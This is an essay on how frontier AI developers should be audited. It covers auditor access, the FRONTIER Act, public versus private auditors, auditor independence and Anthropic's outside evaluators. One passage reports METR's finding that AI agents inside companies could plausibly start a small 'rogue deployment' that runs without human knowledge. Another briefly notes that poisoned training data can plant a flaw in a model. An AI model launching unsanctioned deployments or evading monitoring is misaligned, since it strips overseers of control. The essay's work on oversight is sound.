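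Limits on note-taking are more troublesome. They reduce the risk of a leak, but an auditor who has read hundreds of documents without taking notes may misremember them. Colleagues also can't check the auditor's work. Letting auditors take notes that stay in a locked room at the company would solve much of the problem.

Auditors can put sensitive findings in a confidential annex to the final report. For example, they might publish that they got past a filter in two days, but explain how only in the annex. This works only if someone with authority over the company reads the annex.

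Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not do this. Anthropic and AISI have tried OpenMined software designed to protect both the model and the test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Access under the FRONTIER Act

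The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives different rights to the two kinds of auditor it would create.

| | Large developers: compliance audit | Very large developers: adequacy assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Right of access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the annual audit | The same, for assessments and continuing monitoring |
| Limits the developer may set | Security rules, including review on its premises and restrictions on taking notes and on copying or keeping materials | Reasonable rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
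| Duty to report limits | None specifically, but the report must describe the method and the information reviewed | The report must describe any material limit on scope, access or information |
| Keeping the evidence | Developer keeps the full report | Developer and IVO each keep the full report and supporting material for at least five years |

A developer in either tier that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

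The duty to report limits may prove the most useful difference between IVOs and compliance auditors. If an IVO writes that a developer refused to provide a version without safeguards, the Under Secretary can ask why and treat the conclusions with more caution. A compliance auditor could leave out the same refusal, and a reader would have to infer it from the list of what the auditor had reviewed. Extending the duty to compliance audits would be easy, and I see no security objection, since an auditor can report that material was withheld without revealing it.

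Neither access clause mentions weights, visible reasoning or versions without safeguards, so developers and auditors would probably argue about what is "reasonably necessary". An IVO would have the stronger case for deep access because it must judge whether the safeguards are good enough, whereas a compliance auditor can often check a company's promises from its records. The bill gives the Under Secretary 30 days to review a disputed redaction, but the access clauses contain no similar procedure. The attorney general could sue, but a lawsuit might outlast the six months between reports. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation and say that auditors should count a refusal of access without adequate justification against the company, as financial auditors do.

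OpenAI, which would likely fall into the upper tier, seems willing to accept such terms. It has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### What evaluators have received so far

In January 2026, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some had access to a model before its release, but rarely by more than a few weeks. A handful, including AISI, CAISI and METR, had taken part in deeper pilots. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, these pilots provided at most visible reasoning, model versions without safeguards, a few documents, one staff interview and the company's private assurances.

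Evaluators also ran into practical problems. Companies limited queries so tightly that testing was slow, or updated a model partway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results. A busy provider might switch to a weaker version without telling anyone.

Access improved soon afterwards. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this access as unprecedented.

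METR's access allowed it to investigate whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down. METR could not have reached this conclusion by testing the models alone, because it also depends on how well each company watches its agents.

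The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves. They could also withdraw without METR telling anyone, until they had approved any such information for publication. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. The exercise probably falls between levels 1 and 2. It covered internal models and company practices, which a level 1 audit largely leaves out. But METR relied heavily on what the companies chose to share and, like other evaluators, depended on their goodwill.

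The Hugging Face investigation that summer went deeper into a single incident. Wijk and colleagues quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased some of the others.

METR has since set out what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, according to The Decoder. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Retraining a model without part of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears, would also help. The investigators at OpenAI had only part of this access, and earlier incidents during training were outside their scope. They could therefore explain what the agents were trying to do in July much better than how training had led to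 that behaviour.

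## Who should carry out the audits?

The main proposals for auditing frontier AI all give the government a role, but they differ on whether government staff should test the models themselves or supervise private auditors. A state laboratory can handle classified information but may struggle to hire. Private firms can hire quickly, but they have a commercial reason to please the companies they judge.

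### The candidates

The table compares six kinds of auditor. The ratings are rough, because each kind includes strong and weak organisations and a new law could change their powers.

| Auditor | Competence | Speed | Legal power | Security clearance | Cost to the public | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | High if it can recruit | Slow to expand | As much as the law grants | Easiest to arrange | High | Ministers and legislature |
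| Experts hired by government | High in their speciality | Slowed by tendering | Through the agency that hires them | Case by case | High | The agency |
| Licensed private firm | Can pay for specialists | Fast | Through the licensing law | Case by case | Low, apart from supervision | Licensing body and client |
| Non-profit evaluator | High, but few staff | Fast on small jobs | Usually none | Case by case | Low | Its own board and donors |
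| Accounting or certification firm | High on records and controls, lower on models | Fast on routine work | Usually by contract | Case by case | Low | Professional bodies and client |
| Mixed team | Broadest | Slowed by coordination | Depends on the leader | Only some members need it | Varies | Unclear unless one member leads |

An accounting firm could check whether a company's executives saw a test report before they approved a release, but few accountants could tell whether the test had drawn out everything the model could do. Certification firms, which test products such as electrical appliances, have experience applying written standards, but frontier AI doesn't yet have detailed ones.

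### The case for government testers

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who does the auditing in nine regimes for other risky industries, most of them American. They divided the work into designing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where accidents could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with a few large companies. In aviation, officials take a large part in all three tasks. For radio devices, private bodies collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly check that those bodies are competent.

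Stein and colleagues conclude from this pattern that government staff or government-appointed experts should carry out the most sensitive model evaluations, including tests that need access to a model's internals and tests related to national security. Private firms could audit governance and security and run standard benchmarks, under public supervision.

The need for security clearance is a strong reason for this division. Suppose a tester asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon and receives ten pages of physics. Checking whether the instructions would work requires comparing them with facts that governments keep secret. A private tester without clearance couldn't tell whether a convincing answer was correct.

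The case studies are weaker evidence about whether public auditing works better. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded who does the audits but did not measure how effective they are. In aviation, one of their main examples of public involvement, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after American regulators had left much of the safety certification to Boeing. Even a public body with strong powers can delegate too much or have too little money to check the work.

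Their argument from learning is more persuasive. In several of the industries they studied, including aviation and medical devices, officials used what they learned from years of access to companies' information to write more standard procedures. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government that left AI testing to private firms from the start might never learn enough to supervise them.

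In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory government testing of AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the US Department of Energy test models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a model, even as a free download, without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

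The department would run some of the tests in secret. Its red teams would have to match or exceed the attacks it expected from real misusers, and it would bring in outside assessors where feasible. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because it has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of national security research. The bill would also give it the legal power that AISI and CAISI lack. But a department with many other duties might give AI testing less attention than an independent commission would.

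The bill also tells the department to prepare options for government oversight, including nationalisation, in case its tests suggest that artificial superintelligence is likely. Developers might be reluctant to cooperate with tests run by a department that was also planning how the state could take over their work.

### Could a government hire enough people?

The most common objection to government testing is that public agencies cannot recruit enough specialists or keep up with the companies. Stein and colleagues used two methods to estimate how many people an American agency would need.

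The number of auditors needed for AI can be estimated from the staff of existing regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration has an estimated 1,820 people doing audit-like work, or 29 for every billion dollars of industry revenue. The Food and Drug Administration has an estimated 1,210 for medical devices, or 6.5 per billion. The American generative AI industry had an estimated $25 billion in revenue in 2024, so it would need about 720 auditors at the aviation ratio, or 160 at the medical-device ratio.

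These figures are crude because Stein and colleagues often had to guess how an agency divided its staff between tasks. Revenue also may not track the demand for audits, as they acknowledge, because a company can double its sales without training another model.

Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated how many people an audit of one model would take. They thought one to three people could examine a company's quality management in two to eight weeks, but expert red teaming of a high-risk model would need 10 to 100 people for a month. Tests for tendencies such as deception, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society would each need about as many.

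Together, these four kinds of test would take one person between 40 and 400 months per model. If companies produced ten new models or major updates a year, the agency would need about 33 to 333 full-time staff for these tests alone. The range is wide because the experts disagreed and the methods were immature. The experts replied in early 2024, and AI agents can now do some of the reading and analysis, though people still have to check the results.

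A government agency could realistically employ a few hundred people if Congress paid for it. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. If each employee cost $400,000 a year, including computing, that sum would pay for 250 people.

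Finding the right 250 people is harder, because AI companies want to hire them too. AISI has shown that a government institute can test the most capable models, though the models became too capable for its Zero Energy range almost at once. For busy periods, a government could keep a list of accredited academics and private experts, with terms agreed in advance, so that it could appoint them without a new tender.

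### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues would have private organisations do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. This is partly because they doubt that governments have enough expertise and agility.

They also want to avoid concentrating power over AI. A government already writes and enforces the rules for AI companies, and if it also did all the audits, few people outside it could challenge its judgements. This concern is reasonable because a government that uses a company's models, or sees the company as an advantage over a foreign rival, may not want to find serious faults.

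The most developed theory of private auditing comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that their proposal would affect. They outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue in the later paper that legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI, but that industry should not decide for itself how much risk the public must accept. Under their proposal, the government would set the goals, and private regulators would compete to find the best ways of meeting them.

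Each AI company would have to hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The company could choose its regulator and switch later. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they would all have to meet the government's goals to keep their licences.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this could work for biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license only companies whose tests could give high confidence that attackers could not use a model to make dangerous toxins more easily. The group would decide what counted as high confidence, inspect the companies' work and raise its requirements as attacks improved.

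The prospect of profit would attract engineers and investors to regulation, and a successful private regulator could sell its services in several countries. Each country would still set its own goals and could refuse to license a regulator whose methods it did not trust.

The proposal is most convincing where the government can measure results. For example, it can count car crashes and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many. But counting attacks would not show how well a company tests AI systems for biological weapons risks, because there might be none for years even if the testing were poor. The government would have to repeat some of the tests itself or hire someone else to do so, and would therefore still need many of the skills it had hoped to buy from the market.

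Competition could also make verifiers lenient. King argues that good verifiers would benefit from their reputations, since no developer would want a slow or incompetent one. But a developer might call a verifier slow because it was thorough. Licensing is supposed to stop verifiers from winning business by lowering their standards, but that depends on the government noticing when they do.

Hadfield and Clark accept that regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite as an example the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were largely protected from liability for their mistakes. They suggest that regulators would have a reason to report cheating by their competitors, and that a government could supervise five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies.

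The second advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, where there are only a few developers. If six developers shared four regulators, each regulator would have one or two clients and would depend heavily on each. The government would also hesitate to withdraw a regulator's licence, because that would leave developers with only three to choose from. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies cannot support a competitive market. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching regulators easier, but neither would create more clients.

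It is also uncertain whether enough regulators would form. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical study of regulatory markets, examines whether developers would leave AI companies to start such businesses. These markets therefore seem better suited to widely used AI products, such as hiring software, than to the few companies that train the most capable models.

### Non-profits and mixed teams

Non-profit evaluators such as METR have done some of the deepest outside investigations of frontier models. They can employ specialists who would not join a government, and they have no shareholders who want repeat business. But few such non-profits exist, and they usually need a company's permission to see anything private. A non-profit that publishes a harsh report may not get the same access again.

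Giving approved non-profits a legal right of access would reduce this dependence but would not give them more staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do some of the work, since many already have the technical skills. A biologist, for example, could spend a month each year testing how well a model answers questions about viruses.

There may be no single organisation with enough expertise to carry out a broad audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole result. Suppose an accounting firm leads an audit, a security company tests whether thieves could steal the model's weights, and a non-profit tests the model's behaviour. Someone could corrupt the training data to plant a flaw in the model. The security company might consider this a model problem, and the non-profit might consider it a security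 problem. The lead auditor has to notice that neither is checking for it.

Stein and colleagues suggest that a team for sensitive tests could include government officials, appointed experts and senior people from the AI company. The company's staff could save the team weeks by explaining how the system works. But they should not help write the conclusions, because the audit would then be partly a self-assessment.

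A mixed team also lets a government do only the work that needs its powers. Officials could run the classified tests, leave the others to private specialists, and repeat a sample of those. This arrangement seems the most practical for frontier AI in the next few years, but the government would need to keep enough technical staff to recognise a bad test.

### Deciding who is qualified

Accreditation is formal recognition that a person or organisation is competent to do a particular kind of work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. People without a certificate could still do limited technical tasks, so a virologist who had never studied auditing could contribute.

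Nobody can say how many qualified frontier AI auditors there are, because there is no agreed qualification. Brundage and colleagues want regular public reports on audit capacity and how quickly it is growing. If a law required more audits than competent people could do, auditors would be tempted to rush them.

Fear of lawsuits could also deter auditors. A developer whose sales fell after a critical report might sue, and the lawsuit could ruin a small auditing firm even if its report was accurate. The firm might therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices, without leaving cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm.

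### An auditor of auditors

A qualified auditor can still do careless work, so someone also has to check finished audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to do this, modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the firms that audit public companies.

The board is a non-profit corporation with powers granted by law. An accounting firm must register with it before auditing a company listed on an American stock exchange. The board sets auditing standards, and its inspectors examine the records behind some of each firm's audits. They inspect the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. If an auditor has broken the rules, the board can fine the auditor or bar them from auditing listed companies.

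The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget. Only two of the five members may be current or former certified public accountants, which limits the profession's influence over the board that supervises it.

An equivalent board for AI could work in much the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that a red team spent two weeks attacking a model's safeguards without getting past them. The board's inspectors would read the test logs and might find that the team had worked for only three afternoons. They could then ask a second auditor to repeat the test with the same access. If that auditor got past the safeguards in a day, the board could order a new audit and suspend the first auditor's accreditation.

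Such a board would have far fewer audits to inspect than the PCAOB, so it could probably check every one. But its inspectors would often have fewer established standards to judge the audits against. Accounting has detailed rules about what a company may count as revenue, whereas AI auditors still lack agreed methods for hazards such as loss of control.

The PCAOB's budget for 2026 is $362.1 million (PCAOB, 2025). Most of the money comes from compulsory fees on public companies and securities dealers, which will total $306 million that year (Thomson Reuters). An AI board could also charge developers compulsory fees, so that a developer could not stop paying after a critical inspection.

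But compulsory fees don't protect a board from politics. In January 2026, the SEC approved a PCAOB budget that was 9.4% smaller than the previous year's, after its staff reviewed the board's programmes and spending. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' pay by 42%, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the new salaries better fitted the ethos of public service and that the board's mission "remains crucial". The cuts may have been justified. But Brundage and colleagues favour this kind of body partly because it can pay more than a government agency, and a government that controls the budget can remove that advantage.

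The SEC also expects quarterly meetings and written updates from the board, Thomson Reuters reported, but it has fewer people to read them. Its staff has shrunk by 15% since early 2025. Some divisions have lost as much as 40% of their staff, including the Office of the Chief Accountant, which helps review the board's budget.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI board could be made less dependent on one government if several governments appointed its members and its money came from several sources. This would make it harder for a single administration to weaken the board, but the governments would first have to agree on its powers, and each would have to entrust its companies' secrets to inspectors it had not chosen.

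## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor is independent to the extent that it can report an unwelcome finding without suffering for it. Laws usually ban the most obvious conflicts, such as auditors owning shares in the company they audit. But an auditor without shares may still fear losing next year's contract, a job offer or access to the company's records.

### The parts of independence

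An auditor's independence depends most on who has the power to choose, pay and dismiss it. A company with these powers can look for a lenient auditor and dismiss a strict one. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because auditors notice which of their competitors keep their clients. Taking away only one of these powers may achieve little. If a regulator picks the auditor but the company decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor still has a reason to please the company.

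Money can also reach an auditor indirectly. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, has done no paid evaluations and received no revenue from AI developers as organisations in 2025, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. However, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce does not let funders control what it publishes. Even so, a harsh report on Anthropic might offend donors who supply almost a third of Transluce's income. If their holdings are mostly Anthropic shares, the report might also reduce what they can afford to give.

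*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

The auditor may also do other business with a developer it audits. Suppose a consultancy earns $1 million a year from auditing a developer and $20 million from helping it sell its models to banks. A harsh audit would put the $20 million at risk. The consultancy might also have helped design a safeguard that it later has to judge, which would make it reluctant to find its own mistakes.

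Staff who move between auditors and developers create similar problems. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may still own shares or have friends on the team under review. California's law on AI auditors will ban job negotiations during an audit. Longer bans would better protect independence, but many people who understand frontier models learned about them inside the companies, so strict rules could exclude some of the most competent auditors.

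A company that controls the scope of an audit can get a favourable report from an honest auditor by asking a narrow question. If it also controls publication, it can let the auditor examine everything and then delete unfavourable findings. An independent auditor therefore needs to be able to say publicly what the company kept out of the audit and the report.

When a government is the client, the company loses much of its influence over the auditor, but the government may have its own reasons to avoid bad news. In the police face-matching case, the laboratory was evidently free to reach unflattering findings, but the Home Office decided when to make them public. A government could limit its own influence by fixing the publication date in advance, funding the auditor for several years at a time, and having the auditor send its report to the legislature as well as the ministry.

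### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court required environmental audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

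The system had strong formal safeguards, but auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and close a plant that broke its pollution limits. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

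A better system was the subject of a two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the board, they took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly chose half of them for new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
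- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency carried out back-checks, meaning that it returned unannounced to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a back-check was 20%.
- From the start of the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

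The other half, the control group, continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had a random sample of these plants back-checked too, to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

In the control group, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as below the legal limit. Suspiciously many readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than a violation or an unusually clean result. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, a fall of 23 percentage points.

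About six months after the last audit visits, an independent survey found that average pollution in the treated plants had also fallen, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. The board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most if auditors reported accurately.

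Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The improvement therefore came largely from the incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors. This is a warning to governments that plan to rely on licensing reputable auditors, especially since Gujarat's auditors were already certified and could lose their certification.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treated plant received all of them. Duflo and colleagues have separate, weaker evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. A government that copied only the central fund would be guessing that payment mattered more than assignment or back-checks. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

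Research on factory inspections supports the concern about payment. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, and also when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before. Who paid was not random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the experimental results from Gujarat.

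### What honesty can cost

Penalties for false reports may need to be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in a developer's model. If the auditor reports it, the developer will hire someone else, and the auditor will lose $4 million in future fees. If the auditor issues a clean report instead, there is a one in ten chance that someone will discover the truth.

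An auditor who cared only about money would report the fault if

q × P > F

where q is the chance of discovery, P is the penalty for a false report and F is the value of the lost fees. With these numbers, P must exceed $40 million. Many auditing firms could not pay that much, and a fine larger than everything a firm owns deters it no more than the loss of everything it owns.

The Gujarat reforms changed both sides of this inequality. Random assignment reduced what an auditor could lose by being honest, and back-checks increased the chance of discovering a false report. When both change, the penalty needed to keep auditors honest falls quickly.

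| Future fees at stake | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed, more than |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 10% | $40 million |
| $4 million | 50% | $8 million |
| $1 million | 10% | $10 million |
| $1 million | 50% | $2 million |

Most auditors also care about their work, and many would refuse to lie however much they were paid. But they are more often tempted in smaller ways, such as to drop a suspicious result instead of spending another week on it, or to call a serious weakness "moderate". These choices are harder to detect and punish than outright fraud, so the incentives may affect them more.

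### Few developers and few auditors

In a large market, an auditor caught lying can lose many clients at once. Suppose that each client is worth $4 million in future fees, that telling the truth would lose the auditor one client, and that lying carries a 10% chance of being caught and losing them all. An auditor with ten clients would risk $40 million by lying, an expected loss of $4 million, the same as from telling the truth. An auditor with two clients would risk only $8 million, an expected loss of $0.8 million. Since there are only a few frontier developers, no auditor is likely to have ten of them as clients.

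Random assignment is also less effective when there are few auditors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. If a regulator had four qualified auditors and had to exclude two because of conflicts of interest, only two would remain. Random assignment could still be worthwhile, because the developer could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

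A second team can back-check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney, but two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A disagreement would therefore not prove that the first auditor lied. Back-checks would work best on claims that a second team can verify exactly, such as how often a stored version of a model refused a fixed set of requests, or whether a test report existed before the release meeting.

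Because there are few developers, a government could afford to have a second team check part of every audit. Suppose a report contains 100 claims that can be tested again, five of them false, and the second team checks 20 at random. The team has a 68% chance of selecting at least one false claim, or 20% if only one claim is false. The developer would have to preserve the model version and records that the auditor used so that the second team could repeat the tests.

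If AI auditors were paid for accuracy, based on the claims that others could reproduce, they would have less reason to work on questions that need judgement, such as whether the company is ignoring a hazard nobody has tested for. A flat fee and a separate penalty for proven negligence might be safer.

### The FRONTIER Act's terms

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would forbid the developer and the auditor in a compliance audit from having a financial interest in each other. It would also forbid the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results. These rules would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient auditor next year. In the example, the rules would protect the auditor's current fee but not the $4 million in future fees.

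The bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. The auditor would have to list its staff's conflicts of interest and explain how it managed them, but the bill does not otherwise ban those conflicts. California's auditor law is more specific about staff who recently worked for the company.

The rules for IVOs, the licensed bodies that would assess the largest developers, are stricter. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their sources of funding. IVOs would have to check their staff and leaders for ties to the AI industry. The person in charge of each assessment would certify that the IVO was free of conflicts, and subcontractors would have to meet the same standards. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on how independent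 IVOs were and recommend improvements.

But each developer would still choose its own IVO. The bill sets no minimum contract length and does not require a developer to justify switching IVOs, though the Under Secretary might be able to address this by regulation. An IVO could therefore meet every conflict rule and still worry about losing its client. Jim Germer (2026), writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that it lacks truly independent verification.

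The main sanction for a dishonest IVO would be the loss of its licence. The verification section of the U.S. House of Representatives bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines it sets apply only to developers. Other federal laws against false statements might provide a penalty for IVOs. Losing a licence would be a severe punishment for an IVO with a profitable future, but a milder one for an IVO that had only two clients and expected to lose one of them anyway.

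The bill would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury. They would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused the harm. A company that lost $2 billion in a catastrophic cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had deliberately lied in its report.

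Some immunity is reasonable, because a catastrophe could cause losses far beyond what any auditor could pay. But the immunity would weaken the incentive to be careful, and it does not appear to cover lawsuits that developers might bring over critical reports, which threaten independence most. It would be better to protect honest reports from such lawsuits and to fine dishonest or grossly careless IVOs enough to outweigh the fees they hoped to keep.

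A more optimistic commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that the bill will create a market that attracts engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A larger market could make auditors more independent, particularly if they also worked for banks and hospitals that use AI and so relied less on any one developer. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would also have a reason to hire strict auditors. But the bill does not require anyone outside the frontier companies to buy an audit, so these other customers would have to choose to do so.

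The bill also leaves IVOs exposed to political pressure. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would grant and revoke licences. An administration that wanted a favoured company to release its model quickly could look for a reason to revoke a strict IVO's licence. The bill offers some protection by listing grounds for revocation, giving Congress its own annual report, and letting state attorneys general opt in to receive assessment reports. State officials from another party might then notice if the federal government ignored a serious finding.

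### What the White House accord leaves open

Companies promise in the White House accord to use independent external auditors, but the accord gives little detail about independence. Avani Desai objected that it does not define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring either a strict outsider or the firm that designed its controls.

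Desai recommends that auditors disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. The article discloses that she heads Schellman, which sells such assessments, so tighter professional requirements could bring her firm business and exclude competitors. Her criticism is still sound, because readers can see for themselves that a promise to hire an "independent" auditor means little without a definition of the term.

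One objection to defining independence early is that it could exclude small technical groups that know more about AI than the established assurance firms do. This is a good argument against requiring a particular certificate, but not against making companies disclose what else they buy from their auditors. The board committees that receive the audit reports should also make it harder for managers to suppress a finding, although directors answer to shareholders rather than the public.

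### Anthropic's outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic held that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the team has six researchers, with company laptops and office space. The terms preserve METR's right to publish and limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

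On 5 November, three weeks after this announcement, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

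METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing and can allow for that, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

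METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic evidently did not prevent METR from publishing this unwelcome disagreement.

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Evelyn Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. A month before the detailed terms appeared, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it would not, because METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and too dependent on access that the company could withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in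 a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of such ties.

METR's published disagreement is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. METR is also better funded. In August, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, which should let it hire more people and survive the loss of any one project. But the funding does not remove friendships between people at the two organizations, and METR still has no legal right to be inside Anthropic. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks, but the comparison is weak here because a bank cannot remove its inspectors.

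Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for the public to rely on the private judgement of evaluators, even honest and independent ones. Other researchers need to see the evidence so that they can dispute its interpretation and develop better standards. Redactions therefore do more harm than they would in a financial audit, where outsiders already know the rules that the auditor applied. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is legitimate, but a redaction could expire once the information no longer helped them.

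The consulting company Accenture is a harder case. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding yet exists for this work. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

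On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One of its conditions is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. Accenture seems to fail this condition. Even if Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, the managers responsible for the contract would not want to lose it. A finding that Claude Code was unsafe could also embarrass Accenture, which uses it widely.

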